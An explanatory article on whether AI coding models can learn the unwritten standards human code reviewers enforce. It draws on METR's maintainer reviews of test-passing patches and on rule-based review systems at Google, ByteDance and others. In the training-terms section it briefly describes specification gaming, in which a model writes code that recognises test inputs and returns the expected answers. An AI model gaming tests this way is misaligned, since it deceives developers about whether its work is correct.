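# Learning unwritten coding standards from human code review

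## What code reviewers require beyond the written task

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change to a program, usually before the change enters the shared code. Reviewers look for mistakes, but they also reject working code, for example because it breaks programs that depend on the old behaviour, duplicates something the project already has, or doesn't match the style of the code around it. Often nobody had written the reason down before the reviewer's comment. Human programmers learn such standards by having their work corrected. Reviewers also check code written by AI models, and researchers have begun to ask whether models can learn these standards too, and how to tell whether they have.

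*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces code review back to the formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976, which had assigned roles, checklists and a face-to-face meeting. Open-source projects, whose contributors could not meet, later moved review to mailing lists, where a contributor posted a patch (a set of edits to the code) and anyone interested could reply. GitHub, a site for hosting code, launched in 2008 and popularized the pull request, a proposed change submitted for review before it is merged into the shared code. The people with authority to accept or refuse changes to a project are called its maintainers.

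### From task to merge

A change usually starts from a task description, such as a bug report or feature request. The author, who may be a person or an AI model, edits a copy of the project's code and opens a pull request. Reviewers then see a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, with a short explanation from the author. Automated checks run on the new version, and many teams want these to pass before a person reviews it. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of the GitHub projects examined had set up such checks.

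A reviewer then reads the change and comments on particular lines. The author responds to each comment by editing the code or arguing the point, and uploads a new version. This repeats until the reviewer approves the change or someone abandons it. After approval, someone with permission merges it.

Code reviews tend to involve little back-and-forth. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, analysed the logs of about nine million reviewed changes at Google. The median change altered 24 lines and had one reviewer, and over 80% of changes needed at most one round of resolving comments. Most received no comments beyond the approval. So reviewers often leave only a remark or two, and often nothing, as written evidence of the standards they applied to a change.

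Much of the evaluation of coding models relies on automated checks. One such check, the functional test, runs the code on an input someone chose and compares the result with the expected answer to see whether the code does what the task asks. For example, Pydantic is a widely used Python library that checks data against declared types and converts it back into plain output, a step called serialization. Version 2.12 added an option, `exclude_if`, that leaves a field out of the output when a condition holds. In the announcement's example, a transaction has an `id` of 1 and a `value` of 0, the condition is that the value equals zero, and the output is `{'id': 1}`. A functional test for the option would build that transaction, serialize it, and fail if `value` appeared in the output.

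Such a test covers only the inputs its author thought of. It gives almost no information about the code itself, because a tangled implementation and a clear one return the same `{'id': 1}`. Other tools cover some of the rest. Google's review system, as Sadowski and colleagues describe it, shows reviewers the results of 110 automated analysers, ranging from simple style checks to custom checks written by a single project's team. According to Kamalı and colleagues, as automated checks spread, people were still left to review architectural decisions, naming, clarity, whether the change meets its requirements, and its downstream effects.

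### A change that worked and did not pass review

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of repair tasks built around requirements taken from real review comments, opens with a clear case of a refusal, also from the Pydantic project. A contributor wanted to extend conditional omission to extra fields, which are items in the data that the programmer never declared but has told Pydantic to let through. The first version achieved this by introducing a new representation in the core schema, the structured description that Pydantic builds from a programmer's class and uses to validate or serialize data.

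The reviewer objected that this was a breaking change to a public interface, meaning that code other people had written against the old version would stop working. For example, a tool that reads core schemas and expects the rules for extra fields in a certain form could fail after an upgrade, even if its author had no interest in the new feature. The reviewer recommended adding a separate parameter, `extras_ser_exclude_if`, instead. Old code doesn't use that parameter, so it keeps working. The contributor adopted the suggestion.

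He and colleagues point out that separate tests can check the two requirements. A functional test checks whether the qualifying extra fields are missing from the output. A compatibility test checks whether the existing schema is unchanged and still usable by code written for the earlier format. The first version would pass only the functional test, while the reviewer's proposed design is meant to pass both. The requested behaviour gives no reason to prefer either design.

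### Four kinds of requirement

Reviewers' requirements differ in where the code's author could have found them, and this difference is important for teaching them to a model.

Some requirements are written in the task, such as the one in the Pydantic case that an extra field meeting the condition must not appear in the output. Functional tests mostly check requirements of this kind.

Some requirements are written outside the task, in the project's style guide, contributor's guide or policy page. For example, Pydantic's maintainers promise on its policy page not to intentionally make breaking changes in minor releases of version 2. This promise applies to every change, so a request for a new serialization option doesn't have to include it.

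A third kind is visible only as a pattern in the code. In one of He and colleagues' tasks, a function that exports a data table to the file format of the statistics program Stata should raise an error when given a data type it cannot store, and the further requirement is that the error message name the type. If the neighbouring functions all named the type in their messages and no guide required it, a careful newcomer could work out the rule by reading them. The newcomer could also go wrong, since a pattern in old code may be an accident or a habit the maintainers want to drop. Reviewers do enforce patterns. Most of the Microsoft programmers interviewed by Bacchelli and Bird in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013) said that at least one reviewer on each change checks it against team conventions, such as those for formatting and for naming functions and variables.

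Finally, some requirements come only from the reviewers. Google's guide for reviewers, which Slab reproduces, allows a reviewer to reject a well-designed change because it adds a feature the reviewer does not want in the system. The author may have no way of knowing this beforehand, and the reviewer may not have known it either, because some requirements form only when a person sees the change. For example, nobody at Pydantic had reason to ask for a parameter called `extras_ser_exclude_if` until a contributor proposed something else. Sadowski and colleagues describe how developers at Google use review to establish and evolve norms as well as apply them. In their interviews, some teams wanted most of the design complete before the first review, while others wanted to discuss the design in the review itself.

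Refusals do not always fit one kind, and the Pydantic refusal is an example. It resembles an application of the written promise about breaking changes, but Pydantic's *version policy* lists changes to the contents of the core schemas among those the project will not count as breaking. A contributor who had read the policy closely could have concluded that the first version was allowed. The reviewer may have been distinguishing between what a schema contains and the form in which other code has to supply it, or may have held the project to a stricter standard than its policy does. The account by He and colleagues is too brief to show which. Either way, a contributor could not have predicted the comment from the policy alone.

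For work with AI models, it is useful to distinguish conditions the model was given from those it was not. A stated requirement is a condition given in the task description or in documents supplied with it. An unwritten standard is a condition that reviewers enforce but that appears in neither, even if it is written down elsewhere. Pydantic's promise about minor releases is therefore a stated requirement for a model that was given the policy page, but an unwritten standard for a model that was given only the feature request.

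### Passing the tests and passing the reviewer

A little notation makes it easier to compare studies. Let *y* be a patch. Then:

- T(*y*) = 1 if *y* passes the functional tests, and 0 otherwise.
- R(*y*) = 1 if the reviewer accepts *y* as it stands, and 0 otherwise.

The contributor's first version, *y*₁, passes a functional test of the kind He and colleagues describe but does not satisfy the reviewer, so T(*y*₁) = 1 and R(*y*₁) = 0. If the revised version, *y*₂, works and satisfied the reviewer, then T(*y*₂) and R(*y*₂) are both 1.

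T comes out the same each time for a given patch and test suite, barring unreliable tests, whereas R varies with who is reviewing and when. Of the 873 programmers who answered Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 82% said that reviewers who know the changed files give different feedback from those who do not. Respondents described comments from reviewers who know the files as deeper and more conceptual, while those from reviewers unfamiliar with the code were about naming or style. Review practices also differ between organisations. O'Reilly's *Chapter 9. Code Review*, from a book on software engineering at Google, contrasts companies that have a select group of gatekeepers for the whole codebase with companies that let each team set its own level of review. R(*y*) therefore stands for a particular reviewer's verdict at a particular time, and a model trained to predict it will reflect any disagreement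 among the people who supplied the verdicts.

The patches of most interest here pass the tests but are refused by the reviewer, so T(*y*) = 1 and R(*y*) = 0. This can happen because a patch breaks an unwritten standard or because the tests miss a bug. Suppose a different contributor had written a patch that omits extra fields when Pydantic produces a Python dictionary but not when it produces JSON text, and suppose the tests only try dictionaries. A reviewer who noticed the bug would refuse the patch, so again T = 1 and R = 0. But this patch fails at the task as written, and adding a test of the JSON output would bring T down to 0. No further test of the requested behaviour would do that to *y*₁, which already behaved as requested, according to He and colleagues.

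Better test coverage of the stated task catches missed bugs but not violations of unwritten standards. The rate at which reviewers reject code that passes its tests includes every case with T = 1 and R = 0, whatever the cause. Anyone who uses this rate to measure unwritten standards needs to show what share of the rejections those standards caused. Some rejections will have other causes, such as a stated requirement that no test covered or a reviewer who misread the change.

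A patch that breaches an unwritten standard still does what the task description says, while a patch with a missed bug does not. This distinction is partly a convention. A user whose program stopped working after an upgrade would call *y*₁ a bug, and from that user's point of view the description would be fair. Testability doesn't separate the two categories, because some unwritten standards can be tested. In the Pydantic case, compatibility with old code is testable once somebody thinks of it. He and colleagues rely on this when they turn requirements from review comments into tests of their own. A requirement taken from a real review comment and put into words or into a test is a review constraint, and a change that passes the functional tests but breaks a review constraint is a hidden failure.

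### What reviewers think review is for

If reviewers spent nearly all their effort on finding defects, unwritten standards would be a minor topic. Two studies at large companies suggest otherwise.

Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed 17 developers at Microsoft, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. When asked why they review code, 44% of the programmers ranked finding defects first and 39% ranked code improvement first. Code improvement covers readability, consistency, commenting and the removal of dead code, but explicitly excludes correctness. But in the review comments, code improvements were the largest category, at 29%, split fairly evenly among better coding practices, unnecessary code and readability. Defects made up 14% of the comments, and most were small logical errors such as a wrong expression in a condition.

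Bacchelli and Bird attribute the smaller number of comments about defects to the fact that finding a defect takes more understanding of the change than suggesting an improvement does, and reviewers often lack that understanding. They do not conclude that defects matter less to reviewers. One senior developer they interviewed had seen reviews in which someone commented on the formatting and missed a security problem. The frequency of a kind of comment is therefore weak evidence of its importance, but better evidence of what an author will be asked to change. Judged by frequency, much of what reviewers ask for would not show up in a functional test.

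The early employee who introduced code review at Google told Sadowski and colleagues that its main purpose was to make developers write code that other developers could understand. Finding bugs was welcome but secondary. The employee also wanted more than one person to know each part of the code, so that the knowledge would stay in the company. When the researchers surveyed 44 engineers about a change each had recently put through review, only two said that the comments had revealed a bug. The sample was small and self-selected, but the result fits the Microsoft counts.

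Sharing knowledge is the purpose of review most relevant to learning. Sadowski and colleagues found that developers who had joined Google within the past year typically received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues. They suggest that reviewers ask fewer questions as an author becomes familiar with the codebase, and they take the decline in comments as evidence that review teaches people. The data also fit other explanations, such as reviewers trusting established colleagues and checking their changes less carefully. If the teaching explanation is right, people learn a project's standards from review over months or years. Reviewers also learn about parts of the code they did not write, but R(*y*) does not include what they learn.

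Both studies describe employees reviewing each other's code before AI models wrote many pull requests. Volunteer maintainers reviewing a stranger's contribution may well weigh these purposes differently.

### Training terms, and four views

Four terms from machine learning recur in what follows.

*Preference learning* trains a model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two versions of a piece of work, one of which a person judged better. The two versions of the Pydantic change would make such a pair, with *y*₂ preferred to *y*₁.

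A *reward model* is trained to predict human judgements. In code review, it would estimate something like the probability that R(*y*) = 1. Developers use its score to train another model, so that they don't have to ask a person to judge every attempt.

A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria that a grader grades separately and combines into an overall score. A *blocker* is a criterion that a change must meet to be acceptable, however well it does on the others.

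*Specification gaming* is scoring well on a measure while failing at what it was meant to capture. For example, a model can achieve T(*y*) = 1 by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Similarly, a model trained against a reward model might produce code that only looks acceptable.

There are four main views on how AI models should come to meet reviewers' standards. One is that people should write the standards down, as instructions for the model or as rubrics and tests for its work. Another is that developers should train models on reviewers' judgements, on the grounds that reviewers can recognise acceptable code more reliably than they can define it. A third is that the model should infer the standards from the codebase, which reflects years of accepted changes. The last is that the model should propose *y* and a human reviewer should still decide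 R(*y*).

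## How often reviewers reject code that passes its tests

Which of these views is right matters mainly if reviewers often reject code that passes its tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has studied this twice. In 2025 its staff judged a handful of patches, and in 2026 it paid maintainers to review several hundred. METR concluded from the larger study that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed, even after adjusting for how often they reject good human work. It is harder to establish how many of those rejections concern unwritten standards.

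### A first test on 18 tasks

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) reports how an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. (An agent is a model that can use tools to read and edit files and run commands.) METR chose tasks for which the human author had written tests, hid those tests from the agent, and then ran them on its code. The code passed 38% of the time (95% confidence interval ±19 points).

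METR staff then judged 15 of the submissions by hand, asking whether the project could merge each one without substantial further work. None was ready. The reviewers looked for five kinds of problem:

| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below project standards | 89% | 75% |
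| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Only four of the 15 submissions passed the tests, so the 25% in the top row represents one submission. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing submission mergeable, about a third of the time the original change took.

Four patches are too few to estimate a rejection rate, and the people who judged them did not maintain the projects. Both projects are mature and have strict requirements for documentation and tests, and METR thought agents might do better where requirements are looser. METR's second study used far more patches and had actual maintainers judge them.

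### SWE-bench Verified

The patches for the second study came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks drawn from 12 open-source Python projects. Brand and Denain (2025) explain how it works in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* Each task starts from a merged pull request that fixed a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. The model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix. A grader then runs two sets of tests on the model's patch: tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, and tests that passed before the fix and should still pass. In the notation above, T(*y*) = 1 if every test in both sets passes.

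According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, the company created the Verified subset in 2024 by reviewing 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench with software engineers. It stopped using the benchmark after an audit of the tests.

Most of the tasks are small. The engineers who checked them estimated that 39% would take an experienced developer under 15 minutes and another 52% under an hour. The human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in its earlier study. So most of the changes that reviewers rejected in the second study were short bug fixes, which involve relatively few design decisions to get wrong.

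### Four maintainers and 296 patches

Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 SWE-bench tasks in METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Two maintain scikit-learn, one maintains Sphinx, and one maintains pytest. The pull requests came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. According to the counts in METR's appendix, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 appear to be failing pull requests that METR included as a check.

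METR uploaded the patches to private copies of the projects on GitHub, set back to the time of the issue, and asked the maintainers to review them as they would in real life. It didn't tell them where any patch came from, though it concedes that they may sometimes have guessed. Maintainers could either accept a patch or request changes and give the main reason. They also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

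The setting differed from ordinary review in two ways. Continuous integration, the automated checks that normally run on every new version, did not work on the old copies, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had prompted the agents to write proper ones. This request excluded a problem that METR had found in all four passing submissions in 2025.

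METR assumed that maintainers would also reject any patch that failed the tests. In a check of 31 failing patches across 27 issues, the tests had rejected a valid fix for one issue. Correcting for errors at that rate hardly changed the results.

### The human baseline

As a baseline for the rejection rate, METR also had the maintainers review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of them.

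METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68, the rate at which maintainers accepted the human patches. If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The test score needs no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

This division gives the true share of good patches if maintainers accept 68% of the good ones and none of the bad ones. If they sometimes accept a bad patch, the adjusted score is too high. The 68% baseline is also imprecise because it comes from 47 patches. A rough 95% interval runs from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted score in the example anywhere between 42% and 62%. METR's published error bars don't include this uncertainty.

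The rejections of the other 32% of human patches may not be noise. Brand and Denain point out that half of the benchmark's issues date from 2020 or earlier. A project's standards may have risen since then, so a maintainer who applied today's standards with perfect consistency could still reject a patch that a predecessor had merged. The human patches' progress ratings averaged about 90%, and around 85% of the patches scored 80% or more, which suggests that most were at least close to acceptable.

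### The size of the gap

The adjusted merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score across the five models, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR got a similar result when it counted any patch rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable as a success, so the gap does not depend on maintainers rejecting patches that needed only a small correction.

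Both figures are shares of all tasks, including those where the model failed the tests. Maintainers refused a larger share of the patches that passed, which can be roughly estimated from METR's numbers. The models passed the tests on about 56% of attempts (265 of 475). Subtracting the 34.9-point gap leaves about 21% accepted, so maintainers refused a little over 60% of the passing patches, compared with 32% of the human ones. The adjusted gap gives a refusal rate of about 43%, which METR rounds to "roughly half" in its summary. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) puts the rate at half to two-thirds, depending on the model, which looks like the unadjusted rate.

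The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so their larger gaps could reflect stricter projects, stricter reviewers or both.

METR also asked whether the gap was growing. It fitted a straight line through each set of scores by model release date, and the merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. This finding is much weaker, because the standard error is 5.5 points and the difference is significant only at the 10% level. If the sample includes only models that were the best available when they came out, the difference falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn alone it reverses. METR treats the trend as only suggestive.

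In an appendix, METR expresses the same gap as a difference in time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. METR estimated it by fitting a curve of success against task length, once using test results to determine success and once using the maintainers' judgments.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Horizon judged by tests | Horizon judged by maintainers |
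|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR calls this roughly a sevenfold overstatement. The direction of the difference is more reliable than the estimates in minutes, because nine in ten of the benchmark's tasks would take less than an hour. Task lengths therefore vary too little to fit a curve well, and METR had to extrapolate beyond its data. The fits also appear to use the maintainers' raw decisions. If so, the values in the last column are too low, because even the merged human patches would not have scored 100%.

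### Missed bugs and unwritten standards

METR sorted the refusals by their main reason:

- *Core functionality*: the patch doesn't resolve the issue or has a bug.
- *Breaks other code*: the patch touches unrelated code and stops it working.
- *Code quality*: the code is verbose, departs from the project's standards, or has similar faults.

The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional failures among its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, the merge rate barely changed, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. METR shows the breakdown in a chart without stating the percentages. Simon Ritter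 of the Java company Azul, commenting on the results for LeadDev, noted that maintainers rarely rejected patches for breaking other code.

These categories only partly separate missed bugs from unwritten standards. A failure of core functionality is a missed bug. Broken code elsewhere might be a plain bug or, as in the Pydantic case, a question of how strictly a project protects compatibility. Most breaches of unwritten standards would fall under code quality, but some rejections in that category may rest on written rules. The agents worked in a full copy of each project, so they could read any contributor's guide stored there. Because METR recorded one main reason per rejection, a patch with both a bug and poor style would normally count only as a functional failure.

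Stronger tests give some idea of how many passing patches contain bugs. *SWE-ABS*, which extended the tests of SWE-bench Verified, rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). The stronger tests also reject some correct patches and miss some bugs. For *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), three researchers, assisted by language models, rechecked 60 of the rejected patches, all for the web framework Django. They reclassified eight as correct, seven of them because the new test required a detail that the issue didn't specify, such as the name of a helper function. They also found bugs in three of 30 patches that had passed both sets of tests.

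Suppose that 20 of every 100 passing patches in METR's study had a bug, and that maintainers caught them all. Maintainers refused about 62 of every 100 patches, so they would have refused about 42 of the 80 without bugs. At the rate at which they refused human-written patches, they would have refused only about 26 of those 80. Neither bugs nor this human baseline would explain the other 16 refusals. Unwritten standards might explain these 16 and an unknown part of the 26.

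This is only an illustration, since the two sets of patches came from different collections of models and projects. If maintainers overlooked some of the bugs, as reviewers often do, more of the rejections must have had other causes. Still, maintainers probably missed too few bugs to explain the whole gap.

### The limits of a single attempt

Each model in METR's study had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, so the maintainers were rejecting first versions, which a human contributor would normally get to revise. METR does not claim that the models cannot pass review, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with code quality and project standards.

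The study's other limits bias the result in different directions. Maintainers worked without continuous integration, so they may have objected to formatting faults that an author would usually fix before review. Waiving the requirement for tests helped the models. Some maintainers may have recognised the old human patches, which would have raised the baseline and made the models look worse. METR also notes that it studied part of one benchmark with one agent setup, and that maintainers' standards may change as AI models write more of the code.

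Decisions on live projects also show a difference between AI and human authors. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, reports that projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the human ones. Among pull requests that a reviewer had approved, the rates were 95% and 96%. These figures can't be compared directly with METR's, because live reviewers can often see who wrote a change and the pull requests did not all have to pass a common set of tests.

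### Whether newer models do better

The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, has argued that the gap may not last, because even a tenfold shortfall closes quickly when capabilities double every three to six months (reported in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*). His argument holds only if acceptance by maintainers improves about as fast as the capabilities being measured, and METR's trend data are too weak to show whether it does.

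Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* re-analysed METR's merge rates and concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. It compared three descriptions of METR's five data points: a gentle upward slope, a single step up followed by a plateau, and no change. The post left out one model at a time, fitted each description to the other four, and measured how well it predicted the missing one. "No change" had the lowest average squared error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the slope.

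The data show no clear rise in merge rates during 2025, but they can't rule one out. Taking square roots gives a typical error of about 11 percentage points for the sloped line and 10 for the flat one, a small difference based on only five models. The sloped line is also at a disadvantage when the first or last model is left out, because it has to extrapolate. Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Are LLMs not getting better?* objected that the sample mixes flagship models with cheaper ones and stops before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many users considered a clear step up. Merge rates can also stay flat while the code improves. With Claude Opus 4, many failures shifted from failing tests to falling short only on code quality, but a merge rate counts both as rejections.

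The post's author said that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for later models. There still seems to be no published repeat of METR's study with models released in 2026. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu tested 18 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), but still relied on METR's study for evidence of what maintainers would merge. The models they tested passed the tests on between 64.0% and 89.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks.

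Goel and colleagues measured something close to verbose code, one of METR's complaints. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation, and outside test files the ratio was only 1.09. To find unneeded code, they undid each block of changed lines in a passing patch and reran the tests, counting the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. By this measure, about 11% of the blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, against about 14% in a developer's. But the tests miss some behaviour that the developer intended. When the researchers also counted a block as needed if undoing it caused the same change in behaviour as the developer's own patch, the agents' share of unneeded blocks was 4.5 percentage points higher than the developers'.

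## The case for writing the standards down

If AI-written patches fail review because nobody told the model what the reviewer wanted, one remedy is to give the model the reviewer's requirements in writing. A team can write down each requirement after a reviewer raises it and give it to the model from then on, so reviewers don't have to list them all in advance.

*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, by Microsoft engineers Aggarwal and Ghalaty (2026), describes a simple way to do this. They kept a context file, a file of project instructions that coding agents read at the start of each session. When a reviewer caught a mistake that seemed likely to recur, the engineer who received the comment added a rule to the file and noted where it came from. One early rule required agents to release every resource of a certain type after use. A later rule prohibited them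 from releasing one kind of network client, because the surrounding framework manages it. The team noticed the contradiction during a code review and narrowed the earlier rule.

This small repair shows most of the advantages of written rules. People could read both rules, see the contradiction and fix it by editing a line. If a model had learned the same two lessons through training, nobody could have found the conflict by reading its weights, and correcting it would probably have meant training again. The edited file also applied immediately to every tool that loaded it, and new team members got the full set of rules when they joined.

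Reading a written rule can also expose a mistake in it. Another of the team's rules requires replacing conditions of the form "not A or not B or not C", which Aggarwal and Ghalaty describe as always true, with "not A and not B and not C". But the original form is always true only if A, B and C can never all hold together. For example, a program that should reject any order lacking a name, an address or a phone number needs the "or" form. An agent that applied the rule literally would reject only orders that lacked all three. A programmer who reads the rule can spot this and add the missing qualification.

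There is less evidence that the file prevented mistakes. Aggarwal and Ghalaty tracked nine kinds of mistake and saw no recurrences in 74 "session-exposures". For each mistake, they counted every session after its rule was added, even if the work gave the agent no chance to repeat the mistake. The study covered only 11 sessions over four weeks and had no comparison group working without the rules. Whether agents generally obey such files is a separate question from whether the files are worth writing.

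### Applying documents that already exist

Google had written down many of its standards before it had language models to apply them. It has style guides for 15 programming languages, and for some languages hundreds of pages of further advice. Reviewers often link to the relevant passage when they comment. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google used these links to train AutoCommenter, a model that reads a source file and outputs the location of each violation and a link to the passage that covers it. In the paper's example, a Go function called `Add` has the comment "Return a sum", but by convention Go function comments begin with the function's name. The correct output points to the function and to the Go guide's section on function comments.

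AutoCommenter takes its standards from a written document. Its model was trained on about 800,000 examples from real reviews to learn when a reviewer would cite that document. Traditional tools that check code against fixed rules could not cover 33 of the 50 passages it cited most often.

Vijayvergiya and colleagues estimate that developers resolved about 40% of the comments made by AutoCommenter, Google's automated code reviewer. In a randomised experiment with about half of Google's developers, the researchers detected no change in how long reviews took, how much time developers spent on them or how many rounds they needed, but found a slight increase in coding speed.

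Two problems during the rollout bear on the case for written rules. One was outdated training data. Google changed its written advice on Python imports in early 2022, but the model had still learned the old advice from older comments in its training data. AutoCommenter kept enforcing that advice, and users soon filed complaints. Retraining would have taken too long, so the team filtered out the model's outdated comments instead.

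The other problem was that reviewers did not enforce everything in the documents. For example, the guidance discourages command-line flags in library code, but some libraries are meant to be configured by flags, and reviewers let old code keep using them. AutoCommenter sometimes commented on these cases anyway. It also pointed out missing full stops in code comments, which reviewers often ignore. When 15 developers rated about 370 of its comments, they found 60% useful. Suppressing 17 passages that produced poor comments would have raised this to 74%. After suppressing more passages and making the summaries clearer, the team reached the 80% it wanted before a wider release.

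Even a company with hundreds of pages of standards has unwritten ones about when to apply them. AutoCommenter learned only from comments that linked to a document. The documents it cites account for 68% of past human comments with such links, but this figure excludes comments in which a reviewer asked for something that no document covers.

### Retiring rules that developers ignore

*BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a code review system at ByteDance based on 219 rules for five programming languages. The team took some rules from the company's automated code checks, choosing those that developers already accepted. It derived others from human review comments, which it sorted to find problems that the automated checks missed, such as duplicated code and unclear comments. One model, which ByteDance trained on examples organised by these rules, looks for violations. A second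 model discards any of the first model's comments that it classifies as mistaken.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the rules helped by training a second version of the checker on the same amount of review data, sampled at random. Only 17% of its comments were correct, compared with 57% for the version with rules. When the second model filtered the output, the figures were 31% and 66%. The difference is large, but the test favoured the rules. The test cases came from the same list of categories, and a language model did the grading.

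A comment can be correct and still unwanted. In one case the system objected to the number 100 written directly into the code, as ByteDance's Go standards recommend, and the developer gave the comment a thumbs-down. To detect such rules without asking people to grade every comment, the team measures how often developers change the code that a comment flagged:

Outdated Rate = (comments whose flagged lines someone later changed) ÷ (comments that developers saw)

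The team considers retiring a rule if its comments are usually correct but developers keep ignoring them. It began removing weak rules in week 14 of the period Sun and colleagues report, and by week 18 the Outdated Rate for Go had reached 26.7%. The rate for human reviewers' comments at ByteDance fluctuates between 35% and 46%.

Removing the rules that developers ignore most raises the average, so part of that rise would happen even if no remaining rule got better. The rate also depends on more than whether developers agree with a rule. It was 31.5% for spelling errors but 11.5% for SQL injection, a security flaw that lets an attacker run commands on a database. There were few comments about SQL injection, and some may have been false alarms, but a spelling error is also much easier to fix. A team that retired rules based on this measure alone could lose some that matter.

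Retiring rules this way has since become a commercial feature. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, describes how Cursor's review tool drafts candidate rules from human review comments and from developers' reactions to its own comments. It activates those that gather support and can disable them if they later draw consistently negative responses. Zhao reports that more than 110,000 repositories have enabled the feature and that it has generated more than 44,000 rules. That is fewer than one rule for every two repositories, and the figures don't measure the rules' quality.

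### From instructions to checks

Someone still has to judge whether code follows a rule written in ordinary language. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues for going further and translating what people want into specifications a computer can check. His example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one programmer might keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], while another might drop every number that appears more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. A single test with the expected answer settles which was meant.

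Tests are the lightest kind of specification in Lahiri's scheme. Contracts are the next lightest, and are conditions that the program checks as it runs. For the second reading of the request, the contract would be that the result contains exactly the numbers that occur once in the input. With more effort, people can write logical specifications that a verifier proves for every possible input, or use a specialised language from which a tool generates correct code.

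Models seem to need written standards. *DevIntent* (Haing, Vidra and Setty, 2026) removed requirements from the instructions for 49 small programming problems but kept hidden tests for those requirements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 4.1 passed over 92% of the visible tests but violated the removed requirements in 54.5% and 63.5% of the problems, respectively.

A specification can also be wrong, and Lahiri regards this as the main difficulty. He proposes judging whether a specification is *sound*, meaning it accepts correct programs, and *complete*, meaning it rejects incorrect ones. Expert reviewers once approved a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and none to be repeated. A program that always returns an empty list meets these requirements, so the specification was sound but incomplete.

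Tests can reveal some of these faults, but only the user knows what they wanted, so Lahiri favours asking them with as little effort as possible. TiCoder, a system he helped develop, generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) similarly has the model list the assumptions behind its code so that the developer can confirm or revise them.

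In code review, the person who asks for a change and the person who accepts it may want different things. Lahiri's two properties still apply, so a rule that captures a reviewer's standard should allow the changes the reviewer would accept and catch those the reviewer would refuse. Some standards can become tests, as He and colleagues showed with compatibility in Pydantic, but it is much harder to see how a test could establish that a name is clear. Lahiri acknowledges that most of the evidence so far comes from small, self-contained functions, whereas developers spend most of their time changing existing systems.

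### How Kleene turns a comment into a rule

The most detailed account of rules extracted from review comments concerns Kleene, a system that a Japanese real-estate technology company, GA technologies, built for its own developers. Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, followed its rules from the original comments to their later use. Developers run Kleene on their own work before they open a pull request. Its rules come from review threads, each consisting of a reviewer's comment and any replies, and a language model does all the extraction work up to deployment:

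1. The model screens the threads, keeping those that make a general and valuable point that isn't a duplicate. Of 3,579 threads from 19 repositories, 961 passed.
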